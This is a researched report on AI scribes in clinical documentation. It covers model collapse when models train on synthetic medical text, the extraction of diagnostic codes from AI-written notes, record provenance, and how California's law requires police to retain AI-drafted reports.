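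Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough for the estimates to keep improving, but they improve more slowly once over half of each batch is synthetic. With batches of constant size, halving the squared error of the estimated mean takes about twice as much data if less than half of it is synthetic, and about 32 times as much if 90% is. This result is encouraging about the long run, but a bell curve is much simpler than a medical record, so the result gives little indication of how good a clinical model would be after three or four updates.

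### Five generations of medical text

He, Xiang and colleagues ran the most thorough medical test, reported in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (January 2026). They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and 790 clinical notes from several specialties. They used Qwen3-8B, a far larger and newer model, on 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients at a Beijing hospital.

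The first model in each series, generation 0, was trained on the human text and wrote a synthetic set of the same size. Generation 1 was trained only on that set, generation 2 only on generation 1's output, and so on to generation 4. Each generation started from the original GPT-2 or Qwen3-8B, so the decline had to come from the data, not from repeated training of the same model.

The results for the 790 clinical notes were as follows:

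| Text | Unique medical terms | Unique words | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 18,970 | 17 |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 464 | 18,258 | 81 |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 379 | 10,988 | 214 |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 303 | 7,494 | 440 |
| Synthetic, round 4 | 222 | 5,850 | 787 |

Almost a third of the medical terms disappeared in the first round, while the total vocabulary hardly changed, so counting only the number of different words would have missed the loss. The training set had only 632 notes, and small samples lose rare items quickly, as the first calculation shows. A hospital with millions of notes should lose them more slowly.

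The X-ray reports had no such shortage, yet their vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample of generation 4 reports that the researchers examined. The remaining findings were mostly pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts, which are common.

In the glaucoma notes, the vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but many of the added words were irrelevant. Terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. ICD-10 has separate codes for open-angle and angle-closure glaucoma, so a coder who read only these notes would often have been unable to choose between them.

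### Real X-rays, false reassurance

He and colleagues also trained a model to write reports from 9,781 chest X-rays. They trained each new generation on the real images paired with the previous generation's reports. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% by generation 4.

The model increasingly wrote that patients were well. False reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed something critical, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. These figures appear to be shares of all reports. Average detection of five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%, so the share of patients with such a finding who got a reassuring report was probably much higher than 40%. The model left out real findings but didn't invent more than before.

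The results for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, detection fell from 82% to 30%, but in another, the share of all images in which the model found the condition rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. The share of reports that classed the X-ray as normal was also 95.2%, so the second analysis may have counted the phrase "no pneumothorax" as a case of pneumothorax. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the model had started to find collapsed lungs in almost every image.

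In another experiment, a larger version of GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions from each patient's real diagnoses and medicines. The number of useful instructions, such as when to take a drug or come back for a check-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words. The output also became less and less related to the patient information the model was given.

Two physicians then corrected 100 discharge summaries, 25 from each of four generations, until they considered them fit for use. They didn't know which generation each summary came from.

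| Model's training data | Share of text the physicians changed | AI text they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Synthetic, one round | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| Synthetic, two and three rounds | 87.6% | Under 22% |

He and colleagues conclude that the summaries became clinically useless after two generations. But the top row shows that physicians changed more than half of the text even when the model had learned from human summaries. In the 2024 California pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their scribe's drafts. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the model in this experiment was much weaker than a commercial scribe before any collapse began.

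### Three attempts to prevent collapse

He and colleagues tested three remedies on X-ray reports, again with GPT-2 and four rounds of training on synthetic text. The remedies were mixing in real reports, generating more synthetic reports, and selecting the reports more carefully. Each round used 5,000 reports unless stated otherwise. Perplexity on real reports began at about 5.4.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports at generation 4 |
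|---|---|
| All synthetic | 211.5 |
| All synthetic, rising from 10,000 to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 8.19 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic, with selection | 8.09 |
| 50% real, 50% synthetic | 6.81 |
| 75% real, 25% synthetic | 6.21 |

Real reports made by far the biggest difference. He et al. suggest that models may need at least 50 to 75% real data, but most of the improvement in perplexity came with the first 25%. This early gain fits the results of Shumailov et al., who kept 10% of the original text and saw little damage.

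Perplexity is an average, though, and a model can predict typical reports well without ever producing an unusual one. With 25% real data and no selection, the generated reports contained only 43 different words, compared with 62 in the all-synthetic run. The paper gives two different starting vocabularies, so the counts may not be comparable, but they don't suggest that including 25% real data restored much variety.

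Adding more synthetic reports didn't help. The paper argues that it made matters worse. Perplexity was 346.6 with the extra reports, compared with a mean of 211.5 in the ordinary all-synthetic run, but that run's standard deviation was 209, almost as large as its mean, so the difference may be due to chance. Results also got worse with the children's stories when the collection grew but was purely synthetic. The failure of the extra reports to help isn't evidence against accumulation, because the larger sets contained no real reports.

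For the selection test, the researchers measured how similar the reports were by using a separate language model to convert each one into a list of numbers. They kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favored the most unusual real reports. This raised the vocabulary from 43 to 93 words and kept medical terms at 64.7% of their original density, compared with 48.8% without selection. The method works only if the developer knows which reports are real, and many health records don't show this.

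The same remedy can also affect different biases differently. In a parallel experiment with generated X-ray images, the share of male patients rose from 53.2% to 69.5% when the training data were all synthetic. Training on an equal mix of real and synthetic images brought it back to 52.6%. The age distribution was closest to the original with 75% real images, and using 25% real images did not improve it.

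### A new patient each time

Most of the text models in these experiments generated text without information about a real patient. GPT-2 received the word "Findings" and completed an imaginary X-ray report, whereas an AI scribe summarises a new consultation every time. In the first calculation, the rare finding disappears permanently because no new patients with it are added, but in a real clinic about one patient in 1,000 will still have it next year.

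Suppose a finding belongs in 1 of every 1,000 notes, but a scribe leaves it out 20% of the time. It then appears in 0.8 notes per 1,000. The loss would grow if each new model recorded only 80% of what its predecessor had recorded. After five generations, the finding would appear in 0.33 notes per 1,000 (0.8^5). Whether omissions stay constant or compound like this is probably the most important open question about scribes and model collapse.

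The best evidence that the losses might stay constant comes from outside medicine. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text rephrased real web pages, much as a scribe rephrases a conversation. The rest was textbook chapters that a model wrote from little more than keywords. Training on rephrased pages alone was about as good as training on real ones, and a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds real text was considerably more efficient than either. Training on the textbook chapters alone gave clearly worse results. But Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training, so they couldn't see whether small losses build up over several rounds.

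Rephrasing can also remove medical detail. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that when language models rewrote real clinical notes, the new versions were shorter and tended to drop terms for medical devices and body parts. Some codes depend on those terms.

The X-ray experiment is more worrying because its model collapsed even though it had a real image for every report. The model that received patients' real diagnoses and medicines also collapsed. Access to a patient's information protects a model only if the notes it is trained on reflect that information. If the training reports read "no acute findings" whatever the image shows, the next model learns to ignore the image. Similarly, a scribe that regularly left out what patients said about tiredness could cause a model trained on its notes to do the same, even with the full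 transcript available.

### Edited drafts and old records

Clinicians' corrections put human information back into the notes. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from two AI scribes with the final notes at the University of California, Irvine. In 62,811 sections, clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, reworded 52,542 and inserted 165,939. They inserted an average of about 2.6 sentences per section, though some of these probably came from templates or older notes.

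The clinicians also changed how certain some sentences sounded, more often making them less certain (3,440 sections) than more certain (2,516). The most common of these changes was from "likely" to "possibly". Such edits could keep a suspicion from becoming a firm diagnosis in the next model's training data, and perhaps in the codes.

Cho and colleagues grouped 207 clinicians at Irvine by editing style and found that 175 edited moderately, 28 rewrote heavily and four left every draft unchanged. Clinicians elsewhere edit less, for example at the Australian hospital service. Model collapse consists largely of omissions, which are hard to spot in a draft, so corrections may do less to prevent it than the number of edits suggests.

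No experiment has directly tested what happens when models are trained on AI-written records that physicians have corrected. He et al. had physicians correct the summaries but didn't train the next model on the corrected versions. Repeating the study with the corrected summaries as training data would bring it much closer to how clinics work.

The other safeguard is to train on old records as well as new ones. Hospitals still have the notes that clinicians typed before AI scribes arrived, and a developer who includes them accumulates data, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend. But a developer may have good reason to use only recent notes. After the Boston hospital changed its record system, for example, retraining on recent data alone worked best. Using only recent notes replaces old data with new, which is riskier than accumulating both.

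It is also unclear how often developers train models on AI scribes' notes. He and colleagues write that AI text already enters the training data of later medical models, but the three papers they cite are from 2022 and 2023, before AI scribes were common. They acknowledge that their experiment speeds up the process and that real records may be contaminated more gradually.

### Errors can spread without training

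A model can also pick up another model's errors by reading a patient's record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models existed. They inserted AI-written summaries into the records and had other models write an account of each hospital stay.

The accounts got slightly worse as the share of AI summaries grew. When the summaries made up half of the record, another model rated the accounts 0.47 points less accurate, on a 1-to-5 scale, than when the added text was snippets from earlier human notes. The accounts were no worse when a model reworded human notes but kept their content, so the harm came from what the AI summaries contained or left out, not from their wording.

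Liu and colleagues also added a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as a possibility. It reappeared in 24.6% of the later accounts when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unlikely to accompany that illness. The later accounts nearly always still described it as a possibility, and general quality scores didn't reveal the problem. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reappeared in the later accounts, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

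This loop can occur without retraining, so it could start as soon as a hospital uses one AI tool to write notes and another to summarise them. If software then suggested codes from the summary, an unsupported possibility could be coded as a diagnosis. The study didn't test that step, and its AI text was artificial.

### How much of the record has AI written?

The risk of collapse depends on the share of AI text in the training data, which surveys of clinicians don't measure. *Beyond the AI Scribe* (Akula, 2026) reports that the share of American physicians using voice-based documentation rose from 20% to 29% in under a year. This shows how quickly scribes are spreading, but not how many notes they draft. *Beyond human ears* mentions a health system where scribes covered more than 2.5 million consultations in 14 months, but doesn't give the total number of consultations.

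A few organisations have counted the notes or visits themselves:

| Setting | Period | Share involving a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency department network | May 2024 to June 2025 | About 8% of notes |
| Emergency department at Stanford | Study published in 2026 | 18.2% of visits |
| Vanderbilt University's clinics and emergency departments | By the end of March 2025 | 20.1% of visit notes |
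| Spanish private hospital network | End of a 16-month period | About 31% of outpatient consultations |

The emergency network's figure comes from *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which counted 26,583 AI notes among 315,242. The figure is approximate because the paper also links AI notes to 42,610 visits, which is more than the number of AI notes. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) shows how fast the share can grow. The university had given the scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians only ten weeks earlier.

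These shares are close to or below the mildest mixture that He and colleagues tested, in which 25% of the reports were synthetic and perplexity rose from about 5.4 to 6.2. They are also well below the 50% at which Turgeman and Tirer's estimates begin to improve more slowly. On present evidence, a model trained on all of a large hospital's notes is unlikely to collapse soon. But most of the counts are from 2025 or earlier, and AI use has very likely grown since.

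Notes written with AI scribes can make up a larger share of a hospital's text than of its notes. In the Massachusetts depression study, notes from visits with an AI scribe were 72% longer than notes from visits without one. If 20% of a hospital's notes came from an AI scribe and the same ratio applied, those notes would contain about 30% of the words.

A broader estimate might be possible without knowing who wrote each note. Language models use certain words more often than people do, so their influence can be detected across a large collection of documents even when it can't be identified in any single one. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of biomedical papers at the end of 2025 involved some AI-assisted writing. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for health records, which would be harder to make because scribe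 vendors use different models and templates, and clinicians edit the results.

The share of AI drafts in a training set also depends on which notes the developer chooses. Suppose a hospital has ten years of notes, with the same number from each year, and an AI scribe drafted 20% of the latest year's notes and none of the earlier ones. AI drafts make up 2% of the archive but 20% of a training set limited to the latest year. The share would be higher if the developer used only notes from clinicians who rely heavily on scribes. In the first phase of the Wisconsin project, the median clinician used the scribe in about 65% of visits, so a model trained on recent notes from such clinicians would learn mostly from AI drafts.

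## Can codes be recovered from AI-written text?

The strongest argument against worrying about missing codes is that software could add them later, and it is partly right. A language model that reads "This is type 2 diabetes" and returns the right SNOMED CT code could do the same for a million notes, and GPs could stop picking codes altogether. AI scribes might make this easier, because they write full sentences where a hurried GP might type three abbreviations.

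### The case against data standards

Gabriel Brat, Joshua Mandel and Matthew McDermott raised a broader version of the argument in the journal NEJM AI in 2024. They asked whether health care still needs data standards, which are agreed formats and vocabularies for storing health information. Hospitals convert their records into a standard format in advance so that other software can use them. This is slow and expensive, and a format designed today may not suit a question asked in five years. A language model could instead read the original record and produce whatever structure the user needs.

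Two of the three have kept working on standards. McDermott leads the Medical Event Data Standard, which records only who the patient is, what happened and when, according to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*. Hospitals can use it without first agreeing on a common vocabulary. In *Comments on CMS/ASTP/ONC Request for Information on the Health Technology Ecosystem*, Mandl, Mandel and Gottlieb ask the US government for standardised access to both coded data and notes, partly so that language models can read the notes. The federal health IT office, ASTP/ONC, has proposed dropping some requirements for record systems while building on the FHIR exchange format to support AI tools. All of them still support standards, though the standards seem to be getting less demanding.

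A researcher counting people with diabetes must decide whether "T2DM", "diet-controlled diabetes" and "borderline diabetes" all qualify. A published code list lets others check that decision, which a format can't do. If clinicians stopped entering codes, a person or software would still have to assign them.

One advantage of assigning codes later is that researchers can choose them to suit their question. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* points out that what to code, and in how much detail, depends on who will use the data and why. In German hospitals, different departments code the same tumours for billing and for tumour documentation, according to *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*. A GP has to choose a code before knowing what researchers will ask, but a researcher with the text could later look for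 period pain or money troubles, which GPs seldom code.

### From a sentence to a code

Suppose a note contains the sentence "mother had breast cancer, patient worried about a lump". Software that extracts codes has three jobs:

1. It finds the mentions, which here are "breast cancer", "a lump" and perhaps "worried".
2. It settles the context of each one: whether the note affirms or denies it, when it happened and whom it concerns.
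3. It maps each mention to a code, usually by searching for similar terms and then choosing one of them or none.

| Mention | Context | Suitable code | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "breast cancer" | The mother's, in the past | Family history of breast cancer (ICD-10 Z80.3) | Breast cancer (C50), which turns the patient into a cancer case |
| "a lump" | The patient's, now, if she has found one | Lump in the breast (N63), if the rest of the note confirms it | N63 for a woman who only fears finding a lump |
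| "worried" | The patient's, now | Fear of breast cancer (ICPC X26) | An anxiety disorder (F41) |

The second row can't be coded safely because the sentence doesn't show whether the patient has found a lump, or even that any lump would be in her breast. Software reading the note a year later can't ask her, as her GP could.

The third job is hard because there are so many concepts to choose from, and many differ only slightly. SNOMED CT has 368,285 active concepts, according to *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*.

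### What has changed since 2024

Language models had a bad reputation as medical coders two years ago. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) describes a test in which researchers gave models a code's official description and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, but it got only 33.9% of codes exactly right in ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10 for diagnoses.

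That test measured memory, but many newer systems look codes up. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) gave models 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese and asked for the matching ICPC code. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned codes that are right) with recall (the share of correct codes that the system finds). GPT-4o scored 0.43 from memory. The best model scored 0.87 when given a list of search results to choose from. Taking the first search result without a language model scored 0.80, so most of the improvement came from the search engine.

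Models are still unreliable at producing codes from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models on coding hospital discharge summaries in SNOMED CT. Without a search tool, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced didn't exist in the edition the researchers used.

Invented codes are the easiest errors to fix because a program can check every code against the official list. Codes that exist but are wrong pass this check. When Claude Opus 4.6 was shown exactly which phrases to code, only 52% of the real codes it returned matched the reference.

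### Precision and recall on real records

Researchers have also tested ICD-10-CM coding on discharge summaries. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 100,000 summaries from a hospital in Taiwan, tried it in daily use there, and then tested it on records from a second hospital without retraining.

Cancer registry staff do similar work, reading reports and entering details of each tumour in defined fields. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* (McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared Brim, which uses a language model, with DeepPhe, an older rule-based system, on 330 pathology reports on pancreatic cancer. The table gives their results for T stage, which describes the size and spread of the main tumour. The figures for Brim are derived from its published F1 score and error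 counts.

| Study | System | Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues | GPT-5.2, no search | SNOMED CT | 72% | 45% |
| Born and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, no search | SNOMED CT | 68% | 55% |
| Born and colleagues | KIRI, a dictionary-based program | SNOMED CT | 77% | 78% |
| Dai and colleagues | Trained model, same hospital | ICD-10-CM | 81% | 75% |
| Dai and colleagues | Trained model, second hospital | ICD-10-CM | 69% | 59% |
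| McPhaul and colleagues | Brim | T stage | Over 99% | 96% |
| McPhaul and colleagues | DeepPhe | T stage | 83% | 98% |

For every 100 codes that belonged in the record, the model found 75 at the first Taiwanese hospital and added about 18 wrong ones. At the second, it found 59 and added 27. These summaries were easier to code than a GP's note would be, because every summary at both hospitals had a section for the discharge diagnosis.

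The SNOMED CT figures probably understate what software can do now. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used that product to help produce the reference answers, so a model could lose marks just for using a broader term. They tested three general models, and newer ones are now available. Adding a search tool almost eliminated invented codes but cut recall to about 25%, though the researchers offered only five candidates per phrase and didn't try to improve the search.

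A public benchmark gives a more independent check. Songsiritat (2026), in *SNO-PI*, describes the system that led it in October 2026. The score measures how closely the text the software marked for each concept overlaps with the text human annotators marked, averaged so that rare concepts count as much as common ones. The system scored 0.54, while agreement between annotators, which the organisers treat as the ceiling, was 0.85. In Songsiritat's own tests, a six-model version correctly coded 86% of phrases when its training notes contained an example of the concept, but 69% when they didn't, a difference that would matter in studies of rare diseases.

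The benchmark also doesn't test the second job in the list above. Its rules give denied findings and family history the same codes as conditions the patient has, so a system that coded "mother had breast cancer" as breast cancer would get full marks. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a system could keep patients off a cancer register when only a relative had cancer.

Extracting data from whole patient records is harder than from single reports. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, gave five models the notes and reports of 5,939 patients with seven types of cancer. The best models had F1 scores of around 0.8 for details such as the tumour's grade. They got the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment right only about 55% of the time, though about 85% of their dates were within 30 days of the correct one. The researchers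 had used the registry's diagnosis date to select the documents, which a registry wouldn't yet have for a new patient.

A good average score can also hide poor performance on unusual cases. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, a model that assigned billing codes to radiology reports had an F1 score of 88.6% on a full validation set but 70.3% on a deliberately difficult sample. Another model tended to suggest too many codes, which *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) considers acceptable if an expert makes the final choice.

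Human coders also make mistakes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* cites error rates of up to 20% for manual coding. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases and only about half of their codes were appropriate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that, in another study, reviewers preferred codes chosen by GPT-4 with a search tool to those assigned by emergency department staff. The British GPs in the cancer study coded only 62% of the symptom entries they made, so even mediocre extraction could add many codes to their records.

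None of these studies appears to have tested extraction on notes drafted by an AI scribe. Full sentences and clear headings might raise the scores, but missing or invented details would make the codes worse in ways the scores might not show.

### When the text is wrong or incomplete

Software can't extract information that a record leaves out. *Digital Registrar* describes a system that was 92.0% accurate on pathology reports from its own institution and 77.5% accurate on reports from elsewhere. Excluding fields that the outside reports didn't cover raised the second figure to 88.0%, so missing information accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop.

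For AI-written notes, the biggest gap is likely to be the physical examination, since the Dutch GPs' notes contained a fifth fewer findings and measurements when they used a scribe. If the practice kept the transcript, software could recover symptoms that the scribe left out of the note, but not findings and suspicions that the GP never said aloud, or the GP's judgement about which symptoms mattered.

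Even perfect extraction would carry errors in the note into the codes, such as a sister's diabetes recorded as the patient's. The coded data would also lack both the diagnoses the scribe omitted and those the software missed. If notes contained 90% of diagnoses and the software found 75% of those, the coded data would contain about 68%.

Even accurate background information can lead the software to assign the wrong codes. Dai and colleagues found that including the medical history section improved their model's F1 score. But that section mixes current illnesses with old ones, and the rules allow coding only of illnesses that affect the present admission. They warn that relying on the section could lead to over-coding. Scribes that write longer notes with more background could increase this risk.

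### Who has the text?

Many researchers couldn't use an extraction tool today because databases such as CPRD no longer collect free text. Shareable notes are scarce even for developing these tools, which Songsiritat attributes to privacy. The SNOMED CT benchmark has 272 public annotated notes, which cover about 3% of the eligible concepts.

Access is better in the United States, at least in principle. Mandl and colleagues explain that certified record systems must let authorised users export notes as well as coded data, for one patient or for a whole population. They also complain that many systems handle population exports so badly that the function is of little practical use.

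The most promising solution is for hospitals to run the model on their own computers and send researchers only the codes. *Digital Registrar* ran on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, which many hospitals could afford. Researchers couldn't compare the codes with the notes, so someone at the hospital would need to check a sample for them. Researchers would also need permission to process the notes, and their request would probably meet more resistance than the Foresight project, which NHS England paused after GPs' representatives objected to its use of coded data.

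### When the model changes

Disease trends depend on consistent coding. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues cite research showing that a large fall in pneumonia admissions and deaths between 2003 and 2009 mostly reflected changes in how people coded pneumonia. A new model version could similarly distort disease trends.

Indirect evidence supports this. In the registry study by Fuchs and colleagues, the smaller of two related OpenAI models did about 20% worse than the larger one at recording which side of the body a tumour was on, but better at recording the organ or part of it where the tumour began. Switching from one model to the other would therefore make some registry fields more accurate and others less accurate, even with the same patients and notes. Changing the instructions can also affect accuracy. McPhaul and colleagues raised Brim's average accuracy on their development reports from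 85.9% to 92.1% by rewriting its instructions.

Extraction software could recode the whole archive whenever the coding rules changed, so that every year was coded the same way. Recoding 20 years of notes would be impractical for human coders, and software could do it only if someone had kept the text.

It also assumes that the model performs equally well on old and new notes, which is doubtful if people typed the old ones and AI scribes drafted the new ones. The two Taiwanese hospitals show how a change in documentation can affect performance. The same model produced about a fifth fewer correct codes per 100 true ones at the second hospital. The total number of codes was only 7% lower because more of them were wrong, so a researcher who tracked only the total would have missed most of the problem.

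### Coding during care or afterwards

Software can suggest codes while the clinician is still seeing the patient, rather than extracting them from the text later. Some AI scribes already do this.

| | During care, with the clinician confirming | Afterwards, by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The patient, the examination and the clinician's own reasoning | Whatever is in the text |
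| Who can catch an error | The clinician, if there is time to look | Whoever checks a sample, if anyone does |
| New research questions | Limited to the codes chosen at the time | Open, as long as the text survives |
| New software version | Affects new codes only, which can break a trend | Can recode every year |

Coding during care suits information that will soon affect the patient, such as the data behind allergy alerts and the disease registers that practices use to call people for check-ups. It also suits symptoms and uncertain diagnoses, because only the clinician knows whether "worried about a lump" means the patient has one.

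In hospital billing and cancer registration, trained staff already do the coding after the patient has left, and software can draft the codes for them. In a 13-week randomised trial, Dai and colleagues had ten professional coders process 10,688 discharge summaries, some by hand and some with suggestions from one of three models. Coding was faster with all three models, and the researchers report that accuracy did not fall. An eleventh coder, close to retirement, withdrew because they didn't want to use the AI. The result may not apply to GPs, who have less training in coding and have a patient in the room.

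Coding by machine alone is best for research that can tolerate some errors and measure them. For example, it could estimate how many patients mention money troubles if reviewers checked a sample of notes and corrected the total. It is riskier for studies that follow individuals, where each wrong code puts someone in the wrong group.

Extracting codes from notes later could also fill gaps in the coded record. A practice could search its notes every month for patients whose text mentions type 2 diabetes but who have no code for it, and a GP could confirm each diagnosis before adding the code. At the precision that Dai and colleagues measured in the second hospital, about three in ten suggestions would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable in a list for a GP to check, but not in a diabetes register.

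## Can later users tell which parts of a record AI wrote?

Usually they can't. A diabetes code appears in a database as 44054006 whether a GP chose it after checking two blood tests or accepted it from software without reading it. Provenance, which is information on who or what produced an entry, when, and with which software version, would distinguish the two cases. Some hospitals and vendors already hold a good deal of this information, but little of it seems to reach the people who use the codes later.

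### What each user would need

| Information | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Whether AI drafted the note | An epidemiologist could compare coding with and without a scribe. A developer could keep enough human-written notes in the training data. |
| The software version | An epidemiologist could check whether a jump in a disease rate coincided with an update. |
| The original draft | An auditor could see whether an unsupported diagnosis came from the software or from the clinician. |
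| The clinician's edits | An auditor could see whether anyone had corrected the draft. A developer could train on the corrections. |
| Whether the clinician chose a code or accepted a suggestion | All three could judge how much human thought went into the code. |

An epidemiologist could manage with the software version and a flag for AI use on each consultation. The flag has to cover consultations that produced no codes, because a lost code leaves no entry to label. An auditor needs the AI draft from a particular visit, perhaps years later. A model developer needs to know which text people wrote, since the best remedies for model collapse depend on knowing this.

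Keeping the suggestions that clinicians refuse would also help. A refused suggestion of "fatigue" shows that the GP chose not to code the symptom, whereas if the software suggested nothing, the GP may never have thought about coding it.

### What vendors and hospitals keep

Research projects show that record systems can store much of this information. The Stanford emergency department could identify notes that contained AI-generated characters, and researchers at Irvine had both the drafts and the final notes. But these teams were studying their own institutions' data, and their methods don't help someone working with a national database unless the information is passed on with the codes.

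Vendors differ widely in how long they keep the recordings and transcripts behind a note. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from an American coalition of health systems and technology companies, reports that some delete the audio immediately and others keep it for about 90 days. Vendors keep transcripts for anywhere from seven days to indefinitely, and some don't disclose their practice. An auditor therefore usually couldn't compare a year-old note with the recording.

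It is hard to check what a particular product does. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reviewed 118 scribes marketed to UK clinicians in November 2025. The vendors of 88 made explicit statements about data protection but rarely supplied evidence. CHAI advises buyers to ask for contract terms or an export of the settings rather than rely on a vendor's word.

There are good reasons to delete recordings. A consultation may include remarks about relatives, an affair or a crime that no clinician would write down, and a data breach would expose these in the patient's own voice. Patients may also say less if they know someone will keep the recording. CHAI treats storing recordings only briefly as a way to limit this exposure, and wants contracts to forbid vendors from training models on clinical data without the health organisation's explicit approval.

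The privacy case for deleting drafts is weaker, because most of a draft usually ends up in the record anyway. But drafts also contain errors that the clinician removed. In the California pilot, one draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If a hospital kept that draft, someone could later mistake it for her real history.

Most of the other provenance in the table hardly affects privacy. The software version, or whether a GP accepted a suggestion, reveals almost nothing about the patient beyond what the code already does. CHAI recommends keeping evidence for each consultation of the patient's consent, the clinician's review, the deletion of data, and the model version and safety settings in use. This evidence is intended for accident investigations and lawsuits, but the same log would be useful to researchers. A hospital could keep the log even if it deleted the audio within days.

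### Police reports: the draft that disappeared

Police forces have debated this question in public. Draft One, made by the American company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio. The officer selects a recording, enters the incident type and the level of any charge, and can add details by speaking or typing. The software then writes a draft, with bracketed gaps for information it couldn't find. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that it is accurate, and either submits it or pastes it into the department's own system.

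In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that if an officer pasted the AI-generated text into another system, the original draft disappeared when the window closed, so nobody could tell which sentences the officer had written. An Axon product manager had told a police audience that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

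The logs in Axon's Draft One software recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation found no way to export a list of all the police reports involved. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because its officers had to include a searchable disclosure containing the words "Draft One". Axon was tracking which reports officers used the software for, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

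Axon replied in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that Draft One mirrors how police have always written reports, with only the final, approved version saved, and that officers remain responsible for the content. EFF had already rejected a similar comparison with word processors. A discarded AI draft shows what the software got wrong, unlike text an officer typed and deleted, which shows one person's changes of mind.

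EFF wants police to stop using AI for reports altogether, so it isn't neutral. But its central finding is based on Axon's own description of the product, and Axon defended the practice in its reply without denying it.

### What California changed

California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025, became California's *Penal Code section 13663* and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires police departments to do the following when AI writes any part of an official report:

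- name the program and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence"
- have the officer sign to confirm that the facts are true
- keep the first AI draft for as long as the report itself
- keep a record, for just as long, of who used the AI and which footage it worked from

The law also bars vendors from selling or sharing the information, though they may use it to improve the system. It doesn't explicitly require a record of the software version.

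The president of a California police association told KVPR that an earlier version of the bill would have made departments keep every AI-generated draft and interim version (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025). After lobbying, the legislature required only the first draft. This is a sensible compromise for most purposes, since anyone can find the officer's changes by comparing the first draft with the final report. At the time, Fresno's police said they already had the required audit trail but were still working with their vendor on how to store first drafts.

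EFF pointed out that Draft One, as designed, couldn't meet the new requirement, so either Axon or its customers would have to change. Axon changed the software, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that keeps the AI's draft from before the officer began editing. The guide also describes a report that lists use of the software across a whole department. The retention feature is available only in the United States.

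The feature that saves drafts is off by default, and it was still off in a later edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide*. Axon says departments first need time to update their policies. A California department that never turns it on would have to save its drafts another way to comply with the law. Departments can also set drafts to be deleted along with the body-camera footage, which would break the law if they kept the report longer than the footage. Axon warns against using that option in such cases.

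Even a retained draft doesn't fully show which details came from the officer and which came from the software. Axon's system logs that an officer added details before the draft was written, but it doesn't store what the officer said or typed. If the draft states that a man was shouting, a reader would have to listen to the footage to find out whether that came from the recording or the officer. A doctor who dictates extra findings to an AI scribe would create the same problem.

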